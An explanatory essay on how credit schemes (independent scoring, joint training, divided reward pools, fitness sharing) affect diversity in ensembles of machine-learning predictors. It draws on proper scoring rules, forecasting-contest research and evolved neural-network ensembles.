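# Whether shared reward pools make ensembles of machine-learning predictors usefully diverse

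## Ensembles, scores and three ways to give credit

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of predictors that work on the same problem. A simple rule, usually an average, combines their outputs into one prediction. The technique is old and still common. Random forests, a standard tool for tabular data, are ensembles of decision trees. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, point out that ensembles also produced many landmark results in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, including those of AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet. An ensemble usually predicts better than its typical member, as long as the members do not all make the same mistakes.

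Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make members differ, including by changing how members receive credit. A designer can score each member on its own predictions, score all of them on the combined prediction, or make them compete for a limited reward. Competition can encourage variety because a member that repeats other members' predictions has to share the reward with them. But a member can also become different by becoming worse, so the added variety may not be useful.

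### Predictors, losses and averages

A predictor is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or this morning's air pressure, and returns a number (tomorrow's temperature) or a set of probabilities (80 per cent cat, 20 per cent dog). A loss is the penalty for a prediction once the answer is known. Under the squared loss, if the answer is 6, a prediction of 7 has a loss of (7 − 6)² = 1 and a prediction of 3 has a loss of 9. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers to lower its loss on a collection of examples with known answers. A flexible enough predictor can push this training loss close to zero by memorising the examples, so the loss that matters is the loss on new data, meaning examples not used in training.

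Each predictor in an ensemble is called a member, and the combined prediction is called the aggregate forecast. In bagging, each member trains on its own random resample of the data. Random forests also restrict the trees to random subsets of the input features. The usual method for neural networks is simpler. According to *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), the members share one architecture, dataset and loss, and differ only because training starts from random values and includes random steps.

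Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose M members are each right on average, their errors each have variance v, and any two of their errors have covariance c, a measure of how far they go wrong together. The expected squared error of their average is then v/M + (1 − 1/M)c. With five members and v = 10, the expected squared error is 2 if their errors are unrelated, since c is then zero. If c is 6, it is 6.8, and adding more members of the same kind cannot bring it below 6. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits the full formula, which has a further term for systematic error, to Ueda and Nakano (1996). Averaging does not reduce a systematic error that every member shares.

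### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A badly chosen loss can give forecasters an incentive to report probabilities other than the ones they believe. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, imagine a tournament in which a forecaster believes that outcomes follow a distribution Q and may report any distribution P. Her expected penalty is S(P, Q). The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so that she can't lower her expected penalty by reporting something other than her belief. It is strictly proper if every other report gives her a higher expected penalty.

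Two strictly proper rules recur throughout the subject, and for both, lower scores are better. The squared score, proposed by Brier in 1950 and often called the Brier score, is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 for rain scores 0.04 on a wet day and 0.64 on a dry one. The log score, which goes back to Good in 1952, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores 0.22 on a wet day and 1.61 on a dry one.

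The squared score is proper because a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty only by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has probability q and reports p, her expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report affects only the first term, which is zero only when p = q. If she believes 0.7, for example, her expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9; under the log score, the figures are 0.61 and 0.76. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on this property and contrasts it with trading profit, which an agent can raise by betting heavily on near-certain events without forecasting any better.

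Some intuitive scoring rules are improper. The linear score, for example, gives a forecaster the probability she assigned to the outcome that occurred, so she scores 0.7 if she gave it 0.7. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that this score is improper. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports honestly and 0.7 if she claims certainty, so she has an incentive to exaggerate.

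A small change to a proper score can make it improper. The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigned zero probability to something that then happens, so implementers sometimes cap the penalty. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, includes an option that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Under this cap, a forecaster who believes an event has a 1 in 2,000 chance does best to report zero. If the event happens, she receives the same penalty whether she reported 0.0005 or zero, and if it doesn't, zero scores slightly better. The distortion is tiny here, but it means the reward scheme no longer elicits her exact belief.

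Scoring rules also serve as training losses. The log score, under the name cross-entropy, is the usual loss for classifiers, and minimising it amounts to maximum likelihood estimation. Waghmare and Ziegel also state the general result behind this practice, that a strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value when the predictor returns the true distribution of outcomes for every input. They caution that two strictly proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, however much data there is, so a claim that one forecast is better than another must specify the score used.

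A member's honest forecast is the report that would get the best expected proper score if the member were scored alone, given what it has learned. If a member has learned that it rains on seven in ten mornings like this one, its honest forecast is 0.7, whatever the other members predict. "Honest" is a technical term here and does not imply that a neural network has intentions.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) introduces calibration as an answer to how we should interpret a predicted probability when we observe only outcomes. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting probabilities after training, gives the standard example: of the cases to which a calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.8, about 80 per cent should turn out positive.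 It also warns that even very accurate models, especially large neural networks, often fall short of this.

A forecaster can be calibrated and nearly useless. In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecast of 0.5 every morning is perfectly calibrated and gets an average squared score of 0.25. A second forecaster who says 0.8 on half the mornings and 0.2 on the rest, and whose numbers also match the frequencies, improves this to 0.16. The first forecaster lacks sharpness, which is Gneiting and Raftery's term for the concentration of the forecasts. They describe the goal of forecasting as maximum sharpness subject to calibration, and proper scores reward both.

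A member can also be honest or calibrated without being both. One that has learned to tell wet mornings from dry ones but still outputs 0.5 every day is calibrated if half the mornings are wet, but it isn't honest, because its output leaves out what it has learned. A network that has memorised a small, unrepresentative sample may output exactly what it has learned and still be badly calibrated on new data. Even when every member of a group is calibrated, their average need not be.

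### The ambiguity decomposition

For the squared loss, an exact identity connects the loss of an average to the losses of the members. Krogh and Vedelsby published it in 1994, and it bears the name ambiguity decomposition. Let the members predict f₁ to f_M, let f̄ be their average and y the target. Each member's error splits into two parts:

f_i − y = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(f̄ − y) times the average of (f_i − f̄), and that average is zero because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. What remains, after rearranging, is

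(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_i − y)² − average of (f_i − f̄)².

Under squared loss, the loss of the average prediction equals the members' average loss minus their spread, which is their mean squared distance from the average prediction. Suppose two members predict 3 and 7 and the target is 6. Their losses are 9 and 1, so the average loss is 5. Their average prediction is 5, and each prediction is 2 away from it, so the spread is 2² = 4. The loss of the average prediction is (5 − 6)² = 1, which equals 5 − 4.

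Since the spread cannot be negative, the average prediction never has a higher loss than the members have on average, but it can do worse than a particular member. In the example it only ties with the member that predicted 7, and if the target had been 7, that member would have had no loss while the average had a loss of 4. *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa, 2021) shows that, under squared loss, the average beats a particular predictor only if the spread exceeds the members' average loss minus that predictor's loss. For the member at 7, that difference is 5 − 1 = 4, which equals the spread, so the two tie.

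The identity also shows why maximising spread is a mistake: a larger spread need not improve the ensemble. If the two predictions move from 3 and 7 to 1 and 9, the spread rises from 4 to 16, but the average loss rises from 5 to 17, and the aggregate forecast is still 5 with a loss of 1. The members are much worse individually and the ensemble is no better. This is close to what Jeffares and colleagues observed in networks trained on a common loss, which they named learner collusion. Disagreement counts as useful diversity only if it lowers the loss of the aggregate forecast on new data.

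Two experiments by Wood and colleagues fit this reading. When they added more bagged trees to an ensemble that predicted Californian house prices, the quality of the individual trees stayed constant and all of the improvement came from greater diversity. When they compared ensembles of small networks (20 hidden units each) with ensembles of larger ones (100 units) at recognising handwritten digits, the small networks were clearly more diverse, but the ensembles of larger networks did better because their individual members were so much better. Extra diversity lowers the loss when the members' own quality stays the same.

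### Beyond the squared loss

From here on, diversity means the members' average loss minus the loss of the aggregate forecast. For the squared loss this equals the spread, but the definition also applies to other losses. If the loss is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl, and the aggregate is a plain average, Jensen's inequality guarantees that diversity is never negative. Abe and colleagues therefore call it the Jensen gap.

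Reeve and Brown (2018) note in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* that a classification ensemble's error can exceed the average error of its members. If two of three classifiers give a picture the same wrong label and the third is right, their average error is two thirds, but the majority vote's error is 1. This can happen because counting mistakes is not a convex loss. With a convex loss, the error of the averaged prediction cannot exceed the members' average error.

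The log loss is convex, but its diversity depends on whether the ensemble averages its members' probabilities or their logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities at its last step. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the logit is ln(p/(1 − p)). Wood and colleagues illustrate the geometry with two members that give an event probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97. The average of these probabilities is 0.835. Averaging the logits and converting back gives about 0.90, because the more confident member's prediction is much further out on the logit scale and so has more influence on the average.

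Under the log loss, averaging probabilities in the example gives a diversity of 0.013 if the event happens and 0.553 if it does not, so nobody can compute diversity before knowing the outcome. Averaging logits gives about 0.085 either way. Wood and colleagues prove that, in general, diversity depends only on the members' predictions when logits are averaged, but also on the label when probabilities are averaged. Two experiments that both report "diversity" under the log loss may therefore have measured different quantities. Neither way of averaging is always better. In the example, averaging logits gives the lower loss if the event happens (0.11 against 0.18) and the higher loss if it does not (2.27 against 1.80).

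### Three ways to give credit

The discussion so far has treated the members as fixed. Credit matters while they are still learning, because the loss a member receives determines the direction in which training changes its predictions. Predictions of 3 and 7 with a target of 6 show how large this effect can be.

The simplest scheme scores each member alone. Training minimises the average of the members' losses, and because each loss depends only on that member's own output, this amounts to training the members independently. It pushes the member at 3 up and the member at 7 down, both towards 6. With a proper score, the scheme encourages every member to give its honest forecast, but it does nothing to stop them all from making the same mistakes.

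Joint training gives every member the aggregate's loss instead. The average, 5, is too low, so both members get the same push upwards, including the one at 7, which moves further from the right answer. The scheme trains members to make up for one another's errors, even when this makes them less accurate individually. It is attractive because it trains the ensemble on the same quantity used to evaluate it, so it is a little surprising that Jeffares and colleagues found that independent training did better on new data. Negative correlation learning, as Reeve and Brown describe it, allows intermediate settings by blending the individual and aggregate losses with an adjustable weight.

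In a divided pool, each outcome carries a fixed reward, which the members split according to how well each predicted that outcome. If the split is proportional to probability, two members that gave the outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 receive 75% and 25% of the reward. If both had given it 0.6, each would have received half. The scheme might encourage a member to assign more probability to outcomes that the others underrate, because it would receive a larger share of those rewards. Only relative performance matters, so halving both members' probabilities would leave their shares unchanged. Other versions split the reward equally among the members that were right, or give all of it to the one that came closest.

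Any of these schemes can produce disagreement, but a measured rise in diversity is little evidence that a scheme helps. The decomposition holds on training examples as well as new ones, and it doesn't distinguish members that spread out by specialising from members that spread out by getting worse. A scheme might also improve the aggregate forecast but make the members' individual probabilities unreliable, which matters to anyone who wants to consult one member alone or check one against another. Evaluating any case of shared or contested credit therefore requires checking whether the aggregate forecast improves on new data and what happens to the members' own probabilities.

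## A prize divided in proportion to the probability given to the outcome

The proportional split is also a game that economists use to collect forecasts from small groups of people. It makes a good first case because a little algebra gives each player's best strategy exactly. Each of n players spreads a budget of one unit over the possible outcomes. When one outcome occurs, the players divide a fixed prize V in proportion to what each bet on it. A player's bets add up to one, so they can be read as a probability forecast, and the designer hopes they match what the player actually believes.

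### Why shared beliefs lead to honest reports

Let p_j be the probability of outcome j, s_j the amount one player puts on it, and O_j the amount her rivals put on it between them. Her expected payoff is

V × Σ_j p_j · s_j / (s_j + O_j).

She gains nothing by holding budget back, so she only has to decide how to divide it among the outcomes. Adding a little budget to outcome j raises her expected payoff at the rate V · p_j · O_j / (s_j + O_j)². If this rate is the same for every outcome, she can't gain by moving any amount between outcomes, because each extra unit on an outcome adds less to her payoff than the one before.

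Suppose that all the players know the probabilities and that everyone puts p_j on outcome j. Each player's rivals then put a total of (n − 1)p_j on that outcome, the whole group puts n·p_j on it, and the rate is V(n − 1)/n². Since p_j cancels out, the rate is the same for every outcome. Reporting the shared beliefs is therefore an equilibrium for two or more players, meaning that no player can do better by changing her report alone.

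There is no other equilibrium. If the group put too little on some outcome relative to its probability, at least one player could gain by moving budget there, so in equilibrium the group's totals must be proportional to the probabilities. Given such totals, a player can still gain by moving budget from outcomes where her share of the total is large to outcomes where it is small, unless her share is the same for every outcome. Her own bets must therefore be proportional to the probabilities too.

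This is a little surprising, because the numerator is the linear score, which rewards exaggeration. Dividing by the group's total discourages it. The group gives a likely outcome more total probability, so each unit of probability placed on that outcome earns a smaller share of the prize. When everyone holds the same beliefs, the two effects cancel exactly.

### The game in the laboratory

Between 2014 and 2018, 240 students played this game in a laboratory at Maastricht University. They played 20 rounds in fixed groups of two, three or four, and the prize in each round was 100 points per group member. In each round, every student spread 100 units over eleven possible outcomes for a line moving randomly across a screen. The line started at zero and stopped if it reached +2.5 or −2.5. Ten outcomes were time ranges in which the line might stop. The eleventh, which had a probability of 33 per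 cent, was that it would still be moving after 100 steps.

Half of the students knew the probabilities from the start. Their groups' combined bets moved close to the true probabilities within about three rounds, and group size made no significant difference, as the theory predicts. The other half had to learn the probabilities by watching. Their groups stayed further from the truth but kept improving, and pairs did worse than groups of three or four. Part of that gap came from averaging over more people. After a correction for this, only the difference between pairs and groups of three remained.

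Both halves put too little on the eleventh outcome. The students who had to learn the probabilities put even less on it than the beliefs they stated at the end would justify. This hurt their earnings as well as their forecasts, since a unit placed on a likely outcome that the whole group neglects earns more than a unit placed elsewhere. Still, the error did not ruin the method, since an earlier experiment with pairs had found that the game produced forecasts at least as good as those from players paid by the squared score.

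However, all the students watched the same lines, so they had almost no private information. Members of an ensemble may disagree because they have learned different things, and the equilibrium result provides no guarantee in that case.

### What one better-informed player should report

Suppose that R rivals all report a 50 per cent chance of rain, and that one player has learned something that makes her believe 60 per cent. If she reports r, her expected share of the prize is

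0.6 · r/(r + R/2) + 0.4 · (1 − r)/(1 − r + R/2).

Her best report makes the two rates of gain equal:

0.6/(r + R/2)² = 0.4/(1 − r + R/2)².

Taking square roots gives (r + R/2)/(1 − r + R/2) = √1.5 ≈ 1.22, so r is about 0.5505 + 0.0505R, up to a maximum of 1.

| Rivals reporting 50% | Her best report | Group average if she reports 60% | Group average with her best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 55% |
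| 4 | 75% | 52% | 55% |
| 9 | 100% | 51% | 55% |

The left side of the square-root equation is the group's total on rain divided by its total on no rain. With up to nine rivals, her best report always brings that ratio to 1.22, or a group average of about 55 per cent, as the last column shows. The more rivals there are, the more extreme her report must be to move the average that far. With more than nine, even a report of 100 per cent is not enough.

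The prize works like a betting pool. At 50/50, she thinks rain is underpriced, so she expects a better return from each unit she bets on rain than from a unit on dry weather. Her only reason to hold back is that her own bets worsen the odds. Against one rival, her money is half the pool, so this effect is strong and her bets nearly match the probabilities she believes. But against nine rivals, her money is only a tenth of the pool, and the effect is too weak to stop her from betting everything on rain.

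Her exaggeration can help the aggregate forecast. With nine rivals and a true probability of 60 per cent, the group average is off by 9 points if she reports honestly and by 5 if she exaggerates. The expected squared error above the unavoidable minimum falls from 0.0081 to 0.0025. But if her information was worthless and the true probability was 50 per cent, exaggerating raises this excess error from 0.0001 to 0.0025. Exaggerating makes her own forecast worse in either case. If 60 per cent is right, reporting 100 per cent raises her expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.40. A reader would need to know how many rivals she had and what they had reported to interpret her report as a probability.

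These figures describe one player's best response to rivals who stay at 50 per cent. If the rivals had private information too, all the reports would shift, and the table would not give the equilibrium.

### Exaggeration when one winner takes the prize

Researchers have studied this kind of exaggeration mostly in contests with a single winner. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically push her probabilities towards zero or one, even under a proper score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she believes has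 a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she believes has a probability of 0.8.

Real contestants do behave like this. The same article quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

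One would expect all this to damage the average forecast. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2011), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, reached the opposite conclusion for a contest in which the prize goes to the point forecast closest to the outcome. In their model, every forecaster sees some shared evidence about an unknown quantity and also has a private signal. If the shared evidence is worth b observations of the quantity and the private signal is worth a, an honest forecaster gives her private signal a weight of a/(a + b). In a very large contest, for a no greater than 1, the equilibrium weight is

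(√(a² + 4ab(b + 1)) − a) / (2b),

which is always larger than the honest weight.

If forecasters share evidence worth three observations and each also has one private observation, honest forecasters give the private observation a weight of a quarter. When thousands of them average their forecasts, the errors in the private observations cancel, but three quarters of the error in the shared observations remains. In the contest, the formula gives the private observation a weight of 1, so everyone ignores the shared evidence and the average is right. If the quantity itself varies with a variance of 1, the mean squared error of the average falls from about 1.19 to 1.00, the lowest value possible, while that of each forecaster rises from 1.25 to 2.00.

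The logic resembles that of the betting pool. An honest forecast is most likely to land near the outcome, but most of the other forecasts will be close to it too. A forecaster who gives extra weight to her private signal lands near the outcome less often, but has fewer rivals nearby when she does. The published article, *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013), states that in equilibrium, forecasters generally exaggerate their private information, and that the average of their forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones.

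The result requires forecasters to share some evidence and also hold private information, because the gain comes entirely from undoing the repeated counting of what they share. The organiser must combine the forecasts by a simple average and tolerate poor individual forecasts. Lichtendahl and colleagues put the loss of individual accuracy at roughly 60 per cent or more where the crowd gains most. The proofs concern very large crowds. If each private signal is worth more than one observation, exaggeration alone does not set the forecasters far enough apart, and in equilibrium they add random noise to their reports, which a large crowd averages out but a small one may not.

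Da and Huang (2015), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found the same trade-off in reverse on Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. When users viewed more public information before forecasting, they gave less weight to their private information. Their individual forecasts improved, but the consensus forecast got worse.

The condition on contest size seems to matter in practice. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, asked people to predict how many heads a biased coin would show in 100 flips, after seeing ten shared flips and ten private ones. In contests of ten people, the forecasters did not exaggerate significantly. The risk of having to share a win is low in a small contest, so forecasters have less reason to move away from their best guess.

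Paying people for the accuracy of the group's average led them to exaggerate. Peker placed each participant in a group with four, nine or 29 computer players that used only the shared flips. Participants moved their forecasts towards their private flips by about 4 to 6 points more than people paid for their own accuracy did. Most moved much less than the theoretical optimum, which is understandable because the optimum could exceed the number of flips. In a group of ten, if the shared flips suggested 30 heads out of 100 and the private ones suggested 60, the ideal report was 180.

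Competition can also pull forecasts towards 50 per cent. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) consider a forecaster who is 90 per cent sure of the outcome of each of many events, while her rivals know nothing and report about 50 per cent. With 32 events or more, she has a better chance of winning if she reports 70 per cent than if she stays close to 90. Reporting 70 lowers her expected score but makes it less variable, which protects her lead. This contradicts the common belief that forecasters will report honestly once a contest has enough events. Monroe and colleagues do find that two contestants will be nearly honest if both have a real chance of winning and are uncertain enough about each other's reports.

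Witkowski and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to relying on exaggeration. It improves on a simple average of honest reports, but an organiser who has honest reports can combine them in better ways, for example by pushing the average away from 50 per cent to offset the caution that averaging may introduce. They add that such methods consistently beat simple averaging in practice.

### Dividing a prize without distorting the reports

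Replacing the linear score with a proper one does not solve the problem if each player's score is then divided by the sum of all the scores. Witkowski and colleagues explain that this fails because the sum can differ from one outcome to another. A given score then earns a larger share of the prize when the other players have done badly, so forecasters shift probability towards the less likely outcomes.

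Dividing the prize does not make honesty the best strategy, but subtracting rivals' scores does. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, pay each forecaster her own proper score minus the average score of the others. The payments sum to zero, so the worse forecasters pay the better ones. A forecaster cannot affect the others' average, so she does best to maximise her own expected score, which she does by reporting the probabilities she believes.

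In *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms* (2014), Lambert, Langford and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for a pool that the players fund themselves. Each player's score is 1 minus her squared error. With equal stakes, each of n players receives a share of the pool equal to 1/n plus 1/n times the difference between her score and the group's average. If two players gave the outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, they score 0.84 and 0.36 and receive 62 and 38 per cent of the pool, instead of the 75 and 25 per cent of the proportional split. This additive rule spreads the money more evenly, but each player does best by reporting her true probability, whatever the others report.

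That guarantee assumes that players would not change their beliefs on learning what the others had bet. Lambert and colleagues find a slight bias when players would change their beliefs, though it shrinks as each player's share of the total money gets smaller. They also identify two drawbacks in Kilgour and Gerchak's version: everyone must accept the same possible loss, and a forecaster can gain by entering several times under different names.

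A single indivisible prize is harder. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without randomness can make honesty strictly the best policy, so they use a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score R that lies between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (R_i − average R of the others).

These probabilities are never negative and always sum to 1. The term in brackets cannot exceed 1, so no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. In a field of 100, even a perfect forecaster facing 99 very poor ones has at most a 2 per cent chance of winning a single-event lottery. The formula also cannot be used with the log score, which has no lower bound when higher scores are better.

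With many independent events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster is then almost certain to win if there are enough events, but it takes many. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that, with n forecasters, the number of events needed grows like n log n, compared with log n in an ordinary contest if everyone were honest. They know of no meaningful competition that has adopted the lottery, and they think one important reason is that organisers dislike choosing winners at random.

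### What carries over to trained predictors

A neural network does not form a view of what its rivals will do. But if its reward is its share of a pool, the rivals' predictions are part of the formula that training differentiates. If a member gave the observed outcome a probability s and the others gave it O in total, the gradient of its share is O/(s + O)², the same expression that governed the human player's choice. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the gradients are about 0.31 for the stronger member and 0.94 for the weaker one. (Mixtures of experts use the share in a different way, as a weight on each member's own log-score gradient.)

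These gradients, averaged over the training examples, balance at the same point as a player's rates of gain would. So if training converges, it does so at a point where no member can gain from a small change, and members can come to exaggerate without any strategic reasoning. The equilibrium proof does not guarantee convergence, because it does not cover members that all adjust at the same time.

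The honest equilibrium is also less attractive for an ensemble than for a panel of forecasters. If every member receives the same inputs, learns from the same data and is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, then in the only equilibrium they all make the same forecast. The ensemble then has no diversity, and dividing the pool achieves nothing that independent training would not. On training examples that the members have memorised, they all give the correct answer a probability near 1 and split the reward equally, so little competition remains.

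Competition can therefore help only if the members have learned different things, for instance because each sees a different subset of the input features. In that case the results on exaggeration give some reason for hope, because the members would share part of their evidence and an ensemble usually takes a simple average. But those results apply to large crowds of forecasters who weigh their evidence correctly. If a network has overfitted a small sample, its "private information" is partly noise, and the pool would amplify the noise along with the rest. The contest equilibrium also requires forecasters to add fresh random noise to their forecasts when private signals are strong, and an ordinary network does not do this.

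The truthful rules do not help make members differ, because training an ensemble with either one amounts to training each member independently. Kilgour and Gerchak's rule subtracts the rivals' average score from the member's own. That average does not depend on the member's output, so its gradient is zero, which leaves only the gradient of the member's own score. The equal-stakes version of Lambert and colleagues' rule gives the same gradient multiplied by a constant.

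## Credit split among the predictors that are right

Many classifiers return only a label, without the probabilities that could be used to divide a reward. A simpler rule for these classifiers is to split one unit of reward for each training example equally among the members that classify it correctly. A member receives a tenth of the unit if ten members are right, and all of it if no other member is. This rule, called implicit fitness sharing, comes from evolutionary computation, where researchers breed a population of candidate solutions by keeping the best and altering copies of them. "Fitness" is the score used to choose which candidates survive.

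Suppose that members A and B both classify examples 1, 2 and 3 correctly, and that C gets only 4 and 5 right.

| Member | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

C is right 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, but C earns more because B duplicates A. If every correct answer earned a full unit, C would be the first predictor removed. The pressure to differ is also limited here, since B would earn only 1 if it copied C.

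But keeping C doesn't improve a majority vote, which is right on examples 1 to 3 with or without C. The total payout equals the number of examples that at least one member gets right, whereas a majority vote needs more than half the members to be right. Suppose there are three members and six yes-or-no examples. If each member is right on a different pair of examples, the majority is wrong every time. If each is right on four, arranged so that two members are right on every example, the majority is always right. Each member earns 2 units in both cases, so a high payout is not evidence of an accurate vote. The rule doesn't push members towards the first case, though, because they could still earn more by getting more examples right.

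Sharing the reward can also make the split of votes reflect the true probability in uncertain cases. Suppose that a set of patients look alike on every measurement and 80 per cent of them are ill. With a flat reward, every member does best to answer "ill" for all of them. With sharing, the members that answer "ill" split the reward for 80 per cent of the patients, and those that answer "healthy" split the rest. In a large population, members stop gaining from a switch once about 80 per cent of them answer "ill". The share of votes then equals the true probability, even though each member can only answer "ill" or "healthy". This is the same as the honest equilibrium of the proportional prize, with whole members in place of units of budget. The members that answer "healthy" survive despite being wrong about four in five of these patients. Flexible members can spoil the result by memorising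 which training patients were healthy, which earns them a large reward but doesn't help with new patients.

### Evolved neural-network ensembles

Liu, Yao and Higuchi used this rule in EENCL, a method for evolving neural-network ensembles that they published in 2000. Duell, Fermin and Yao reimplemented it with the original settings in *Diversity creation in local search for the evolution of neural network ensembles* (2006). The method starts with 25 small networks, each with one hidden layer, and trains them for five passes through the data. In each generation, it copies two randomly chosen networks, adds random noise to the copies' weights and trains the copies for another five passes. It then scores all 27 networks by fitness sharing and keeps the best 25. After 200 generations, the surviving networks become the ensemble.

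The networks' training loss includes a correlation penalty, which discourages each network from erring in the same direction as the others. EENCL therefore encourages diversity through both this penalty and credit sharing, and we can't tell from its success which mechanism is responsible. According to Duell and colleagues, the original experiments gave results competitive with several other classification methods. On the Australian credit-card and Pima diabetes data, EENCL did best when the ensemble took the answer of the network with the highest output. That makes sense if sharing produces specialists, because a single specialist can't win a vote but can give the most confident answer.

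To isolate the penalty, Duell and colleagues set its strength to zero and left everything else alone, including the sharing. They ran both versions 30 times on four datasets, training on a third of each dataset and testing on another third. The accuracies with simple averaging were almost the same:

| Dataset | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 87.6% | 87.3% |
| Breast cancer | 97.2% | 97.2% |
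| Diabetes | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| Heart disease | 78.9% | 79.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were the differences under majority voting or the highest-output rule. The highest-output rule had no general advantage this time. Duell and colleagues suggest this may be because their networks saw less training data and had less chance to specialise.

The penalty did not reliably make the networks more varied either. It lowered the correlation between their outputs on the credit and cancer data, as expected, but raised it on the other two datasets. Duell and colleagues attribute this to the penalty and selection favouring different kinds of diversity. The penalty pushes a new network's outputs away from the others' outputs, but the network survives only if it classifies enough examples correctly, preferably ones that the others miss. Selection can therefore remove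 the variety that the penalty created.

Duell and colleagues conclude that EENCL does not need the penalty on these datasets but does need the sharing. Their experiment supports the first claim but doesn't test the second, because both versions used sharing and neither was compared with a population selected on plain accuracy. The surviving networks did disagree on some examples. On the diabetes data, a typical network was right on about 183 examples, but all of them were right together on only 86. For breast cancer, the figures were 226 and 219. However, networks that start from different random weights also disagree without sharing, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the disagreement came from the reward.

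Related work on the method gives some reason to doubt the sharing rule. *Maintaining population diversity by minimizing mutual information* criticises the rule as an inaccurate measure of how similar the networks are and replaces it with one based on the information their outputs have in common. *Evolving neural network ensembles by fitness sharing* points out more generally that when an algorithm scores individuals, they may keep improving while the ensemble does not. *Implementing negative correlation learning in evolutionary ensembles with suitable speciation techniques* adds that the penalty can fail to produce accurate, diverse ensembles if the technique for keeping the population varied is poorly chosen.

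Reward sharing does not take the members' probabilities into account. A network that gives the right label an output of 0.51 receives the same credit as one that gives it 0.99, provided that this output is each network's highest. Training determines the output values. Without the penalty, each network trains on its own squared error, which is a proper score, and sharing only determines which of the trained networks to keep.

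### When there are many weak clues

Equal splitting also serves as a simple model of a market, where its limits are easier to see. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) considers a yes-or-no outcome that depends on n independent factors. Each factor x_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability and has an importance β_i, and the outcome is the sign of Σ β_i x_i. Each agent in a large population observes one factor and votes according to its sign. If a share ρ_i of the agents observes factor i, the group's prediction is the sign of Σ ρ_i x_i. When these shares are proportional to the factors' importance, the two sums always have the same sign, so the group is always right.

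Nobody assigns the agents to factors. They drift towards whichever factors earn more, because agents with low rewards imitate agents with high ones. Only a correct vote earns anything, and the amount depends on z, the share of all agents who voted the same way. Mann and Helbing compare three reward functions:

- flat: 1 for every correct vote;
- market-like: 1/z, which is a fixed prize split equally among everyone who was right, and so the same rule as fitness sharing;
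- minority: 1 if z is below one half, and nothing otherwise.

In simulations with between 3 and 10,000 factors, almost every agent chose the most important factor under flat rewards. With 10,000 factors of varying importance, that factor alone predicts the outcome correctly only about 51 per cent of the time. Market-like rewards raised the group's accuracy to about 65 per cent, still below the roughly 80 per cent it would achieve with equal numbers of agents on every factor. Minority rewards raised the group's accuracy to close to 100 per cent. The equilibrium was the same whether the agents started out evenly spread or with half of them on the most important factor.

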